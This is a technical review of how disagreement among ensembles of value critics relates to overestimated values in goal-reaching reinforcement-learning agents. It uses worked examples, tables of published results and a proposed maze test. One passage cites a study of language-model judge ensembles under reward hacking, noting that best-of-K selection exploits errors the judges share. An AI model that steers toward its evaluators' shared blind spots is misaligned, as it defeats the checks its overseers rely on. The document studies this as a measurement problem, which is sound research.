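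Researchers still haven't settled how cautious an agent should be when its critics disagree by a given amount. Werge and colleagues had the algorithm learn the weight on disagreement during training, with one weight for the critics' shared target and another for the policy. The first soon became pessimistic, while the second stayed neutral or slightly optimistic, so the best weight for learning values may not be the best for choosing actions. *Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies* (2026) measures disagreement in the critics' gradients as well as in their values. This can reveal critics that give an action the same value but have gradients that would change it in opposite directions.

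A raw standard deviation of 0.5 may be large in one task and small in another, so Upadhyay sets aside part of the data, measures the TD errors there, and divides the ensemble's standard deviation by a high quantile of those errors. Without this step, the score on one hopping dataset fell from 59 to 16. An ensemble of five also did worse than an ensemble of three, because its members disagreed more and the penalty became too strong.

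Upadhyay concludes from a further test that no single penalty weight suits every task. The evidence for this is thin because the test used one random seed, and a weight of zero beat a weight of one on both tasks the paper cites (82.5 to 77.4 and 58.1 to 13.7). The test does show how much a badly scaled penalty can hurt performance. This kind of calibration makes the spread comparable between tasks by dividing every state's spread within a task by the same number. It can therefore change how many states set off an alarm, but not which of two states in the same task looks more uncertain.

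## Does disagreement rise where goal-reaching values are too high?

Disagreement can warn of exploited errors only if critics disagree most about the goals they rate too highly. Most published evidence concerns the weaker claim that critics disagree where data are scarce or where their errors are large in either direction.

### Scarce data, large errors and overestimates

Each of these claims needs its own test.

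| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Critics disagree where data are scarce | A map of disagreement matches a map of the data, or disagreement rises in a region that researchers deliberately removed from the data |
| Critics disagree where errors are large | Disagreement has a high rank correlation with the absolute gap between predicted and measured returns |
| Critics disagree where values are too high | An alarm based on disagreement has a high detection rate for overestimates and a low false-alarm rate |

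A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the inputs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The detection rate is the share of overestimates that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other inputs that set it off.

Scarce data need not produce large errors, since a critic may extrapolate correctly across a stretch of open floor. Large errors need not produce disagreement either. Werge and colleagues split the error of the ensemble mean into a systematic bias $B(x)$ and a noise term that averages zero over random starting weights and training noise. If the noise of the $N$ critics is independent with standard deviation $s(x)$, the expected squared error of the mean is

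$$B(x)^2 + \frac{s(x)^2}{N}.$$

Disagreement estimates $s(x)$ but does not directly measure $B(x)$. If five critics scatter around the correct distance with a standard deviation of 5 steps, their mean is typically off by about 2 steps. If they instead scatter by only 1 step around a distance that is 10 steps too short, their mean is off by about 10 steps.

The spread also doesn't show whether the values are too high or too low. An alarm based on it therefore responds the same way to goals that look closer than they are and goals that look farther than they are, although only the first kind would attract the agent. Disagreement can track overestimates only if something else links the two, such as critics that tend to extrapolate upwards or an agent that picks options because errors make them look better.

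### Evidence that critics disagree where data are scarce

The most direct goal-conditioned evidence is a map in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023). Their method, GOAT, trains five value networks, each on its own targets, and uses their disagreement to weight the training data. In a test environment, a point moves around a plane by up to one unit per step in each dimension. The researchers fixed the start at the centre and computed the standard deviation of the five networks for goals on a grid from −10 to 10 in both directions, spaced 1 apart. They plotted its reciprocal, which should be high where data are dense, and found that it was higher near positions that the recorded trajectories had reached more often.

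This supports only the claim about scarce data. The map doesn't show returns, and the researchers judged the match by eye. They could easily have added the errors, because the shortest route to any goal on an open plane follows from its coordinates, and running the agent would have given its actual returns. There were also overestimates to measure in this environment. A standard agent with hindsight relabelling, trained on ten expert trajectories, never reached a test goal, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions.

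Distance to the goal makes disagreement harder to interpret. In their robot tasks, Yang and colleagues ranked 10,000 relabelled samples by a training weight that rises with disagreement, and the samples with higher weights had goals further from their starting states. Distance and scarcity are hard to separate in relabelled data, because a trajectory of 50 steps contains 50 pairs of states one step apart but only one pair 50 steps apart. A critic ensemble could therefore match the density of the data fairly well by disagreeing more about distant goals, even if it disagreed no more about rare distant goals than about common ones.

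Deliberately removing training data gives stronger evidence because it changes coverage without changing the task. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, tested this with critics that predict future safety costs rather than distances to a goal. For 15 fixed policies, they retrained the ensembles after removing one region of the data, and again after removing the same amount of data without targeting that region. They measured how well disagreement identified the missing region using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random input from the region has higher disagreement than a random input from elsewhere. Guessing scores 0.5. Targeted removal raised the AUC by 0.168 in one comparison and 0.099 in another, with 95% intervals that exclude zero. Noise in the training targets can also make critics disagree, but targeted removal still raised the AUC by 0.126 and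 0.110 over controls with added noise.

So missing data can cause disagreement, at least for these critics. However, Hou and colleagues also found that the size of the disagreement did not generally track prediction error, so an ensemble's disagreement can show where data is scarce without showing where errors are large.

### Query the Agent: which predictions should disagree?

In *Query The Agent*, Alverio, Katz and Barbu (2022) compared disagreement about values with disagreement about the next state as measures of uncertainty, using an agent that chooses practice goals while learning to cross a maze. They reasoned that the agent should learn fastest if it practises where it is most uncertain.

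Their agent has three critics, and each has a second output layer that predicts the next state. Both outputs use the critic's last hidden layer, so the researchers expected the two predictions to improve together. To score a previously visited state as a candidate goal, the method computes the standard deviation of the three next-state predictions and averages it over eight random actions. It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and draws a goal with probability proportional to

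$$\max(626\,\epsilon - 591,\; 0),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the rescaled score. The probability is zero unless $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.94, so the agent practises only on goals at the very top of the scale. This may be why learning slowed markedly when the researchers added a little random noise to the scores, and collapsed when they added more.

When Alverio and colleagues replaced next-state disagreement with disagreement among the Q-values, the agent learned far more slowly. They compared the two over 12 random seeds in M-shaped mazes of several lengths. They attribute the slower learning to a Q-value having three sources of error (the reward, the next state and the value of that state), while a next-state prediction has only one.

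Two features of the design probably added to the gap. First, all three critics learned from the same target, the lower estimate of two critics drawn at random, and sharing a target stops disagreement from building up along a route. Second, with only three critics, the relative standard error of the sample variance is 100%, so a rule that accepts only the highest disagreement scores will often pick goals on which the critics disagreed by chance, a form of the winner's curse. The comparison is therefore evidence against value disagreement in small ensembles with shared targets, but less clear evidence against it in larger ensembles with independent targets.

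The outcome measure was also learning speed, not value error. Next-state disagreement is myopic in the sense used by Zanger and colleagues, because it misses gaps in the data further along the route. It may be enough to choose where to practise, but not to warn about a distant goal.

Alverio and colleagues mapped the critics' errors for one seed in one maze. The absolute difference between the mean predicted value and the optimal value was larger far from the start, and so was the uncertainty of the next-state predictions, so the maps don't show whether uncertainty is higher where the error is larger among goals equally far away. The error map also omits the sign of the error, so it cannot distinguish goals that look too close from goals that look too far.

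### A rank correlation of 0.943, from six points

*Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurement against actual returns. Its algorithm trains two distributional critics on a shared target. The test used one OGBench puzzle task with a fixed goal and eight training seeds.

The researchers took 128 recorded state-action pairs held out of training and moved each action towards a random one in six stages, from no change to full replacement. At each stage, they had the agent take the resulting action and then follow its usual policy, and they averaged the returns over 64 runs. The absolute error is the absolute difference between this average and the mean prediction of the two critics. To measure disagreement, they gave both critics the same random noise and compared their predicted returns, so that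 a wide distribution of returns would not count as disagreement. They also measured what they call unsupported mass, the probability that the critics assign to returns above the 95th percentile of returns in the dataset.

The rank correlation with absolute error was 0.943 for disagreement and 0.886 for unsupported mass. These figures compare the averages at the six stages, not the individual pairs. For six items, the rank correlation is

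$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{35},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. If two neighbouring items swap places, the sum is 2 and $\rho = 0.943$. With two separate swaps of this kind, the sum is 4 and $\rho = 0.886$. So the reported values correspond to one and two such swaps.

Only 12 of the 720 possible orderings of six items would score 0.886 or higher, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But any quantity that rises as actions become more random would score about as well, including the stage number. Averaging can also hide a very weak correlation between disagreement and error across individual pairs, which an alarm has to judge one at a time. Suppose that disagreement and error share a component that rises from stage to stage, and that each also varies independently between pairs with three times that component's standard deviation. The correlation across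 individual pairs is then $1/(1+9) = 0.1$. If each stage averages 1,024 independent measurements (128 pairs times eight seeds), the correlation across stages is 0.99.

The same problem also appears in language-model research. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an audit by Landesberg in which a judge's overall correlation with the labels greatly overstated its ability to pick the best of four answers to the same prompt, because most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. The paper also cites Gleave and Irving's finding that an ensemble of language reward models produced uncertainty estimates that were only weakly related to error.

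Li and colleagues report overestimation from a separate experiment that made the critics more pessimistic by giving less weight to high returns during training. The fixed version applied the same degree of pessimism everywhere, while the adaptive version applied more where the two critics disagreed. The table gives overestimation as a fraction of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns in the dataset.

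| Training | Overestimation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No added pessimism | 0.380 | 0.490 |
| Fixed, strength 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.505 |
| Fixed, strength 0.3 | 0.220 | 0.455 |
| Fixed, strength 0.6 | 0.105 | 0.365 |
| Adaptive, strength up to 0.6 | 0.165 | 0.515 |

The fall in overestimation proves little by itself, because lowering all estimates would also reduce it. The success rate is more informative. Interpolation between the two strongest fixed settings gives a success rate of about 41% for a fixed rule that cut overestimation to 0.165, compared with 51.5% for the adaptive rule. This suggests that using disagreement to set the pessimism concentrated it on estimates that were too high. However, the difference is only about twice its standard error, and the experiment lacks an important control, a rule that applies the same mix of pessimism strengths to randomly chosen inputs.

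### Random pairs and chosen pairs

Li and colleagues moved the actions in random directions. A random move usually goes partly in a direction where the critics diverge, so disagreement grows. Training a policy on the critics may instead move its actions in the kind of direction An and colleagues warned of, where all the estimates rise together.

The same problem affects goals. Afrin and Shihab analyse it for a system that generates $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from several language-model judges. Applied to critics, their model writes the error of critic $i$ as $c + u_i$, where $c$ is common to all critics and $u_i$ is individual. If these parts are independent, then

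$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{N}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{N-1}{N}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

Disagreement measures only the errors that differ between critics. Averaging the critics' values shrinks those errors but leaves the errors that all the critics share, which disagreement cannot detect. *CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed minimum to its uncertainty estimate for this reason.

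Suppose an agent chooses among 100 goals, all 20 steps away, by selecting the one with the shortest mean prediction from five critics. Each critic's error combines a common error with a standard deviation of 2 steps and an individual error with a standard deviation of 4 steps, all normally distributed. The common error accounts for 20% of a single critic's error variance but 56% of the variance of the ensemble mean. On average, the selected goal looks 6.7 steps too close, and 3.7 of those steps come from the common error. With 50 critics, the selected goal still looks 5.2 steps too close, and 4.8 of those steps come from the common error.

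Choosing goals by their mean prediction does not change the distribution of disagreement if errors are normally distributed, because the spread of a sample is then independent of its mean. An alarm that goes off for 5% of random goals also goes off for 5% of the chosen ones, even though the chosen goals look 6.7 steps too close on average and the random goals have an average error of zero.

The result changes if individual errors are much larger for some goals than for others. The agent then tends to choose goals with large individual errors, as in the earlier example with 90 familiar and 10 unfamiliar goals. The critics disagree on those goals, so the alarm goes off more often for chosen goals than for random ones. Whether selection helps or hurts the alarm therefore depends on which errors dominate, and this can differ between tasks.

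Matters get worse once the agent uses the alarm to rule goals out. Suppose a maze has 1,000 state-goal pairs, each truly 20 steps apart:

- For 900 pairs the data are plentiful, and every critic is nearly right.
- For 90 pairs the data are scarce and the critics disagree widely. The mean prediction is more than 5 steps too short for half of them and too long for the rest.
- For 10 pairs a wall stands in the way, and every critic predicts about 8 steps.

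On a random sample, an alarm that flags the 90 scattered pairs detects 45 of the 55 serious overestimates (82%), with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. But if the agent discards every flagged pair and picks the closest-looking one that remains, it will always pick one of the ten pairs separated by a wall, so the alarm detects none of the overestimates the agent acts on.

Choosing from more candidates favors overstated values more strongly, but the effect grows slowly. Afrin and Shihab prove that, when errors have suitably thin tails and average zero over the $K$ candidates, the expected overstatement of the chosen candidate is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ bounds the variance of the mean's error. The bound is about 3.0 standard deviations for 100 candidates and 5.8 for the 16 million pairs in the graph of Opryshko and colleagues. It also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores,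 but only if the errors stay within the same limits given everything the search has tried so far. A policy that trains against its critics for a million steps could easily break that condition, and a test on random pairs before training would not reveal the failure.

### A test for goal-reaching agents

No study appears to have compared random with optimiser-selected pairs for a goal-reaching agent. Li and colleagues measured returns but didn't let an optimiser choose the test actions, while Afrin and Shihab studied selection among answers from language models. A simulated maze would allow both measurements:

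1. Train ten goal-conditioned critics and a policy, then freeze them. Ten critics, as in *VaDar*, reduce the relative standard error of the sample variance to 47%.
2. For each start, draw $K$ goals at the same shortest-path distance, computed from the maze's map, and let the agent choose the one that looks closest. With $K=1$ the pair is random. Larger values, such as 10, 100 and 1,000, strengthen the selection.
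3. Repeat the choice using one critic, the ensemble mean and a pessimistic estimate, because each rule selects different errors.
4. Send the agent to each chosen goal 20 times and subtract its average discounted return from the predicted one.
5. Set the alarm on random pairs so that its false-alarm rate is 5%. Keep that threshold for the chosen pairs, and report the detection and false-alarm rates for every $K$.

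Holding the true distance constant in step 2 keeps distant goals from being confused with unfamiliar ones. Matching random and chosen pairs by predicted distance instead would hide the effect of selection, because a random pair with the same predicted distance as a chosen one is likely to have a similar underestimate of the true distance.

The measured returns are noisy, which can make the critics look worse than they are. If a critic is exactly right but the average return over 20 trips has a standard error of 2 steps, the squared gap between them will still average 4. Afrin and Shihab's remedy for noisy reference scores also works here. The researcher splits the trips into two independent halves, computes the gap for each and multiplies the two gaps. Because the noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, the product on average equals the true squared error.

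Comparing the predicted return with the shortest path's return, as well as the agent's own, helps to separate bad values from a bad policy. If the prediction exceeds the shortest path's return, no policy could achieve it, so the value is too high. If it lies between the two returns, the prediction may be right for a competent policy, and the agent may be getting stuck.

The test needs many trips, but a simulator can supply them. Estimating a detection rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 overestimates. If 5.5% of random pairs are overestimates, as in the maze example, finding that many takes about 4,500 random pairs and 90,000 trips. This would rarely be practical on a physical robot, and an offline agent could not do it.

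If the detection rate falls as $K$ grows, that would mean the agent is increasingly choosing errors its critics share, so a good score on random pairs would overstate the protection. If the rate stays level or rises, that would suggest the exploited errors are mostly specific to single critics, so adding critics with independent targets should help. If the agent continues to train its policy against the critics, the researcher has to repeat the test, because the new policy may reach errors that the old one did not.

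## Should an agent avoid goals on which its critics disagree?

A cautious agent lowers the score of any goal on which its critics disagree. Some successful training methods instead send the agent to those goals on purpose. Either approach can be right, because failure is far more serious in some settings than in others, and only an agent that is still learning can benefit from it.

### A pessimistic rule for choosing goals

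The cautious rule applies the lower confidence bound to goals. For each candidate goal $g$, an agent in state $s$ computes

$$\text{score}(g) = \mu(s,g) - \beta\,\sigma(s,g),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the critics' values. It picks the goal with the highest score, and declines them all if even that score falls below a threshold.

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 without discounting, so a value of −12 means the goal is 12 steps away. Goal A has a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 1, goal B has a mean of −9 and a standard deviation of 4, and the threshold is −15.

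| $\beta$ | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | −9 | B |
| 0.5 | −12.5 | −11 | B |
| 1 | −13 | −13 | tie |
| 2 | −14 | −17 | A |
| 4 | −16 | −25 | decline both |

The choice switches from B to A at $\beta = 1$. With discounting, the agent should convert values into steps before applying the rule.

Whether A is the better choice depends on how closely the spread matches the error of the mean. Suppose the true values of such goals average −20 with a standard deviation of 5, and that all errors are normally distributed. The best guess for a goal's value then lies between its predicted value and −20, and is closer to −20 when the prediction's error is larger. If the error of the mean is as large as the spread, the best guesses are −12.3 for A and −13.3 for B, so the agent should prefer A. But if five critics make independent errors, the error of the mean is only the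 spread divided by $\sqrt{5}$. The best guesses are then −12.1 for A and −10.2 for B, so the agent should prefer B, although a fixed $\beta$ leads to the same choice in both cases.

### Subgoals and goals set by a user

The agent chooses its own subgoals, so if the critics disagree about one, it can usually try another, and rejecting a good subgoal does little harm. The main risk is too much caution. Critics often disagree more about distant states, so a large $\beta$ makes the agent favour subgoals that are easy to reach but bring it hardly any closer to the final goal. Scoring both the path to the subgoal and the path from there to the final goal helps, because a subgoal next to the agent leaves a long and uncertain second path.

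When a user sets the final goal, the agent has less freedom. If the user asks for B, going to A is a failure, even if A is close. The agent can only attempt B, decline it or ask the user about it.

This choice depends on the cost of failure. Let a success be worth 1 and a failure cost $c$, and let $p$ be the probability of success. Attempting the goal is worth $p - (1-p)c$ on average and declining is worth 0, so the agent should attempt the goal if $p > c/(1+c)$. Now suppose the agent has $T$ steps in which to arrive, and that its error is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The condition becomes

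$$\mu - \beta\sigma > -T, \qquad \beta = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{c}{1+c}\right).$$

This is the pessimistic rule with a threshold of $-T$, and $\beta$ could be set by how bad a failure is relative to how good a success is. If a failure is 20 times as bad as a success is good, $\beta$ is 1.67. If they matter equally, $\beta$ is 0 and only the mean counts. If a failure is a tenth as bad as a success is good, $\beta$ is −1.34, so disagreement counts in the goal's favour.

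With $T = 15$, the agent reaches A in time with a probability of 99.9% and B with a probability of 93.3%. At $c = 20$ it should attempt A and not B. But declining B gives up a goal that the agent could probably reach, so asking the user may be better. Suppose asking reduces the agent's payoff by $q$ and the user knows whether the agent can reach the goal in time. Asking is then worth $p - q$, because the agent makes only the attempts that will succeed. Asking is better than declining B if $q$ is below 0.93, and better than attempting A immediately only if $q$ is below 0.03.

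A user's goal also differs from a subgoal in that it wasn't chosen for its high rating. The choice of goal therefore introduces no winner's curse, although the agent's choice of actions and subgoals still does. Alarm rates measured on random state-goal pairs should carry over better to users' goals than to subgoals, unless the user picks from a list that the agent has ranked.

The door task of Zanger and colleagues comes close to testing whether an agent should decline uncertain goals, because the agent could reject the colours it was most uncertain about. The comparison with random rejection shows that the uncertainty was informative, but not whether it added information beyond the predicted values.

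### CFHRL takes the lower of two values

Ke, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a pessimistic estimate to judge subgoals. Their offline method, CFHRL, trains two value networks and turns the lower of their two values into a cost:

$$D(s,g) = \max\!\big(0,\; -\min_i \hat{V}_i(s,g)\big).$$

For two critics, the minimum is exactly $\mu - \sigma$, so CFHRL applies the pessimistic rule with $\beta = 1$. The penalty for any one pair is noisy because the spread of two critics is an unreliable measure.

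At the start of each planning round, the target is the final goal. If its cost from the current state is at most a set threshold, the agent heads for it. Otherwise a planner network proposes a closer target, and the agent checks that one in the same way. In the maze tasks the threshold is 100, which corresponds to about 138 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.995. The cost uses the lower of the two networks' values, so a target passes only if both networks estimate that it is within that distance.

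For each training pair $(s,g)$, CFHRL draws 16 candidate states $w$ from the recorded data and scores each by the longer of its two legs, $\max\{D(s,w), D(w,g)\}$. The planner learns to imitate the candidates, giving more weight to those with lower scores.

Using recorded states is itself a safeguard. Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev (2021), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals*, warn that a planner free to minimise the same kind of score may propose impossible robot poses or other states that look close to both the start and the goal but can't be reached. Their remedy also keeps subgoals near recorded states. This protects against unfamiliar states but not against unfamiliar pairs of states, since a recorded state may lie behind a wall that no trajectory crosses. Critic disagreement could help detect such pairs.

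Ke and colleagues argue that subgoal selection can tolerate fairly large errors. Suppose the goal is 100 steps away and one candidate subgoal lies exactly halfway. If the error in every candidate's score is below 15 steps, the best-scoring candidate will have no leg longer than 80 steps, so the agent makes progress even if it misses the midpoint. However, this limit must hold for every candidate. If one candidate has a leg of 90 steps that is estimated at 45, the agent will prefer it to the midpoint, which scores 50. Taking the lower of two networks' values, which corresponds to the longer distance, prevents this if the second network estimates the leg at 75 steps, but not if both estimate it at 45.

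On 11 OGBench tasks, CFHRL averaged a 37.5% success rate, compared with 23.2% for HIQL, an earlier method that sets subgoals at a fixed time scale. In the largest point maze, with data made up of short trips, CFHRL succeeded 57% of the time and HIQL never did. CFHRL did worse than simpler methods at moving cubes. On the single-cube task, it scored 23%, compared with 68% for a method without subgoals.

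These results don't show that pessimism helped. Ke and colleagues tested several parts of CFHRL separately. On the largest point maze, with data from long trips, the full method scored 82%. Forcing exactly three rounds of refinement lowered the score to 17%, and using random recorded states as subgoals lowered it to zero. So the stopping rule and the choice of subgoals both matter. But every version used the same value networks, and none replaced the minimum with the mean or a single network.

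Success on this maze rose from 58% with one training candidate to 82% with 16. It was 79% with 32, but the difference between 16 and 32 was well within the variation between runs. More candidates mean stronger selection, which could have made the planner imitate more overrated states. The results suggest that the benefit of choosing among recorded states outweighed any harm from exploited errors on this maze, at least up to 16 candidates.

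CFHRL never declines a goal. If no target passes the threshold within the allowed number of refinements (three in the mazes), the agent heads for the last one the planner proposed, despite the warning from the pessimistic estimate. That may be reasonable in a benchmark, where a failed episode only lowers the score. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that badly calibrated costs could lead the planner to choose poor subgoals, especially for states outside the data.

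### Practising where the critics disagree

An agent that is still learning, by contrast, chooses goals in order to improve. *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto, 2020) proposes a method called Value Disagreement Sampling. Before each practice episode, the method draws candidate goals at random, computes the standard deviation of three critics' values for each, and picks a goal with probability proportional to that standard deviation.

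They expect disagreement to peak at the edge of the agent's ability. The critics agree that easy goals have high values and that hopeless goals have low ones. They still disagree about the goals in between, which the agent reaches only occasionally, often through a random action. Maps of two mazes fit this account, as the region of highest disagreement started near the agent's starting point and moved outwards as the agent improved.

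The method learned faster than the alternatives on most of 16 tasks, which included mazes, a robot arm and a robot hand. Ten critics did no better than three in the maze tests, and squaring the standard deviation or otherwise reshaping it made little difference. In *Query the Agent*, by contrast, value disagreement worked poorly and a little noise in the scores slowed learning. Two design differences may explain this. Zhang and colleagues train each critic on its own targets. They also sample goals in proportion to disagreement, so one noisy estimate matters less than it would under a rule that accepts only the top few per cent.

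High disagreement alone may still send the agent too far afield. AdaGoal, which Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2022) introduce in *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, adds a limit on distance. Its rule is

$$g_k \in \arg\max_{g}\; \mathcal{E}_k(g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{D}_k(g) \le L,$$

where $\mathcal{D}_k(g)$ is an optimistic estimate of the distance to $g$, $\mathcal{E}_k(g)$ estimates how large the remaining error may be, and $L$ is the distance within which the user wants the agent to be competent. Optimism keeps a goal eligible until there is evidence that it is too far away. The agent practises the most uncertain eligible goal and stops when the largest remaining error estimate is at most a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.

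In an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the stopping rule guarantees with high probability that the agent's final list includes every goal within $L$ steps and none beyond $L + \varepsilon$, and that its policy for each listed goal takes at most $\varepsilon$ more steps than the best possible one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this requires about $L^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ steps of practice, and Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The list also gives the agent a principled way to decline goals later, since it has practised until it can tell which ones are within range. The proofs use error bounds based on the agent's experience rather than a critic ensemble, which the paper treats as a practical approximation for neural networks.

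DISCOVER, by Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, is for an agent that has to learn to reach one distant target $g^\star$. Starting from $s_0$, it picks practice goals from states it has already reached at least once, choosing the one that maximises

$$\alpha\big[\mu(s_0,g) + \beta\,\sigma(s_0,g)\big] + (1-\alpha)\big[\mu(g,g^\star) + \beta\,\sigma(g,g^\star)\big].$$

The first bracket favours goals that the agent can reach or is unsure of reaching. The second favours goals that seem, or might be, close to the target. The method fixes $\beta$ at 1 and adjusts $\alpha$ during training, giving more weight to the first bracket when the agent fails too often. A success rate of about 50% on practice goals worked best.

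Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested DISCOVER on point mazes with two to six dimensions. Methods that don't direct exploration toward the target didn't reach a 10% success rate within 50 million steps in mazes with more than three dimensions, while DISCOVER solved mazes with up to six. This is because the number of places to explore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while the length of a path to the target need not. The researchers also prove, under strong simplifying assumptions, that the number of episodes needed to reach the target grows in proportion to its distance and doesn't depend on the size of the goal space.

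The bonus for uncertainty in the second bracket protects against trusting the critics too much. If the critics wrongly favour one direction, an agent that follows their mean alone may never find the target. Too much caution can also stop the agent from reaching the target in a reasonable time.

The differences between these rules are easiest to see in an example. Suppose that the agent has reached each of four goals before, and that the critics give these predicted distances and standard deviations, in steps:

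| Goal | From the start | From the goal to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 5 ± 0.5 | 55 ± 5 |
| West | 15 ± 6 | 70 ± 5 |
| East | 18 ± 4 | 35 ± 8 |
| Far | 40 ± 10 | 40 ± 10 |

The pessimistic rule, applied to the distance from the start, picks Near for any positive $\beta$. Value Disagreement Sampling picks Far 49% of the time, West 29%, East 20% and Near 2%. AdaGoal with $L = 20$, using the ensemble's mean and standard deviation in place of its own estimates, rules out Far and picks West. DISCOVER with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$ picks East.

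### When is an uncertain goal worth trying?

Suppose a robot can recharge at either of two stations. One is known to be 12 steps away. Its critics' mean estimate for the other is 14 steps, with a standard deviation of 4, and their errors are normally distributed. For a single trip, the robot should go to the known station. Trying the other station once takes 2 extra steps on average, but there is a 31% chance that it is closer, in which case the robot can use it on every later trip. Averaged over all possibilities, this saves 0.8 steps per later trip, so the robot should try the other station if it will make at least three more trips.

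The result changes if failure has serious consequences. Suppose any trip longer than 20 steps drains the battery, and rescuing the robot is equivalent to 1,000 steps. The experiment then loses 69 steps on average, and the robot needs 87 later trips to recover them. If the robot's critics and policy are frozen and it keeps no record of its trips, it never recovers the lost steps, because it learns nothing from the experiment. Seeking goals on which the critics disagree therefore makes sense only if failure has minor consequences and the agent can learn from the attempt.

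Both conditions hold in the experiments above. The agents practised in simulators, where a failed attempt wastes at most one episode and the next begins with a reset. AdaGoal's guarantee assumes a similar reset, an action that always returns the agent to its starting state. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that without such an action, some environments take exponentially longer to explore, because the agent may get stuck in places from which it can't easily return. A physical robot has no such action after it falls down a staircase.

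Hindsight relabelling lets the agent learn even when it misses its goal. The agent also learns more from outcomes it can't predict. An attempt with a 50% chance of success yields one bit of information about whether the agent can reach the goal, compared with 0.29 bits for an attempt with a 5% chance. This fits the success rate that worked best for DISCOVER.

An agent could therefore use the same critics in both settings, adding a multiple of $\sigma$ while it practises in a simulator and subtracting a multiple when it works for a user. Yang and colleagues have objected to pessimism throughout an offline agent's training, although the lack of a practice phase would seem to favour it.

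### GOAT and the objection to pessimism

GOAT, the method of Yang and colleagues, learns by weighted imitation. It trains a policy to copy recorded actions, with more weight on actions that its five critics rate as better than the policy's usual choice. Disagreement enters through an extra weight on each state-goal pair,

$$u(s,g) = \min\!\big(1,\; 0.5 + \tanh(k\,\tilde\sigma(s,g))\big),$$

where $\tilde\sigma$ is the critics' standard deviation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $k$ is a setting between 1 and 2.5. A pair on which the critics agree gets a weight of 0.5. With $k = 2$, a pair gets the full weight of 1 once its rescaled disagreement reaches 0.27. GOAT thus pays up to twice as much attention to uncertain pairs. The reasoning is that the user's future goals are unknown, and that the policy is least likely to be badly unprepared for them if its training covers all pairs evenly.

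Yang and colleagues tested GOAT on simulated robot arms and hands. In 17 tasks, the starting position or the goal lay outside the region the data covered. For example, the robot might push a box only on the right side of a table in the data but on the left side in the test. Nine other tasks used familiar starts and goals. The table gives average success rates in per cent. HER stands for hindsight relabelling, and DDPG is a standard algorithm that trains a policy to maximise a critic's value.

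| Method | How it learns to act | Familiar goals | Unseen goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG+HER | Maximises the critic's value | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| MSG+HER | Maximises $\mu - \beta\sigma$ over five critics | 68.5 | 43.1 |
| CQL+HER | Maximises a critic trained to give unrecorded actions low values | 68.7 | 46.5 |
| WGCSL | Weighted imitation | 88.1 | 62.1 |
| GOAT | Weighted imitation with extra weight on uncertain pairs | 90.3 | 67.9 |

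Yang and colleagues conclude that pessimism can inhibit generalisation to new goals. The two pessimistic methods did much worse on unseen goals than the two imitation methods. But this comparison doesn't show whether an agent should avoid uncertain goals, because the agents didn't choose their goals. Each had to attempt 200 random goals per task.

In MSG+HER, pessimism affects only the choice of action for a given goal. Suppose two actions have mean values of −20 and −22 for an unfamiliar goal, and the critics' standard deviation is 6 for both. The penalty lowers both scores by $6\beta$, so the agent still picks the first action. Pessimism changes its behaviour only if the critics disagree more about one action than about another. With a rule for selecting goals, the agent would instead compare this goal with others and might reject it.

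The methods also differ in much more than pessimism. WGCSL and GOAT copy recorded actions, which is itself a form of caution, while the other three train a policy to maximise a critic. The maximising methods struggled even with familiar goals. MSG+HER, for example, never succeeded with the robot hand. It trailed WGCSL by 19.6 percentage points on familiar goals and 19.0 on unseen ones, so most of the gap probably has little to do with whether the goals were new.

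Comparisons between more similar methods are more informative. CQL+HER is DDPG+HER with one pessimistic term added to the critic's training, and that term nearly doubled success on unseen goals, from 23.7% to 46.5%. Too much pessimism did hurt, however. As the weight on disagreement in MSG+HER rose, performance on familiar goals kept improving, but performance on unseen goals peaked at a weight of 5:

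| Weight on disagreement | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar goals | 60.1 | 65.4 | 68.5 | 69.9 |
| Unseen goals | 41.0 | 42.4 | 43.1 | 39.4 |

This result is the best evidence for the objection, though the fall from 43.1% to 39.4% is modest. It also means a designer who tuned the weight only on familiar goals would choose too much pessimism for unseen ones.

A simpler test shows how pessimism can confine an agent. On the open plane described earlier, ten expert trajectories covered mainly the upper half of a circle, and the test goals lay all around it. CQL+HER stayed in the upper half and reached 39% of the goals, or 45% with its best setting, while GOAT reached 86%. When the goals were on a circle twice as large, CQL+HER reached at most 9% with any setting, while GOAT reached 48%. Extrapolating from the data works well on an open plane because the right action is to head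 for the goal, but the same extrapolation could be wrong in a maze with walls.

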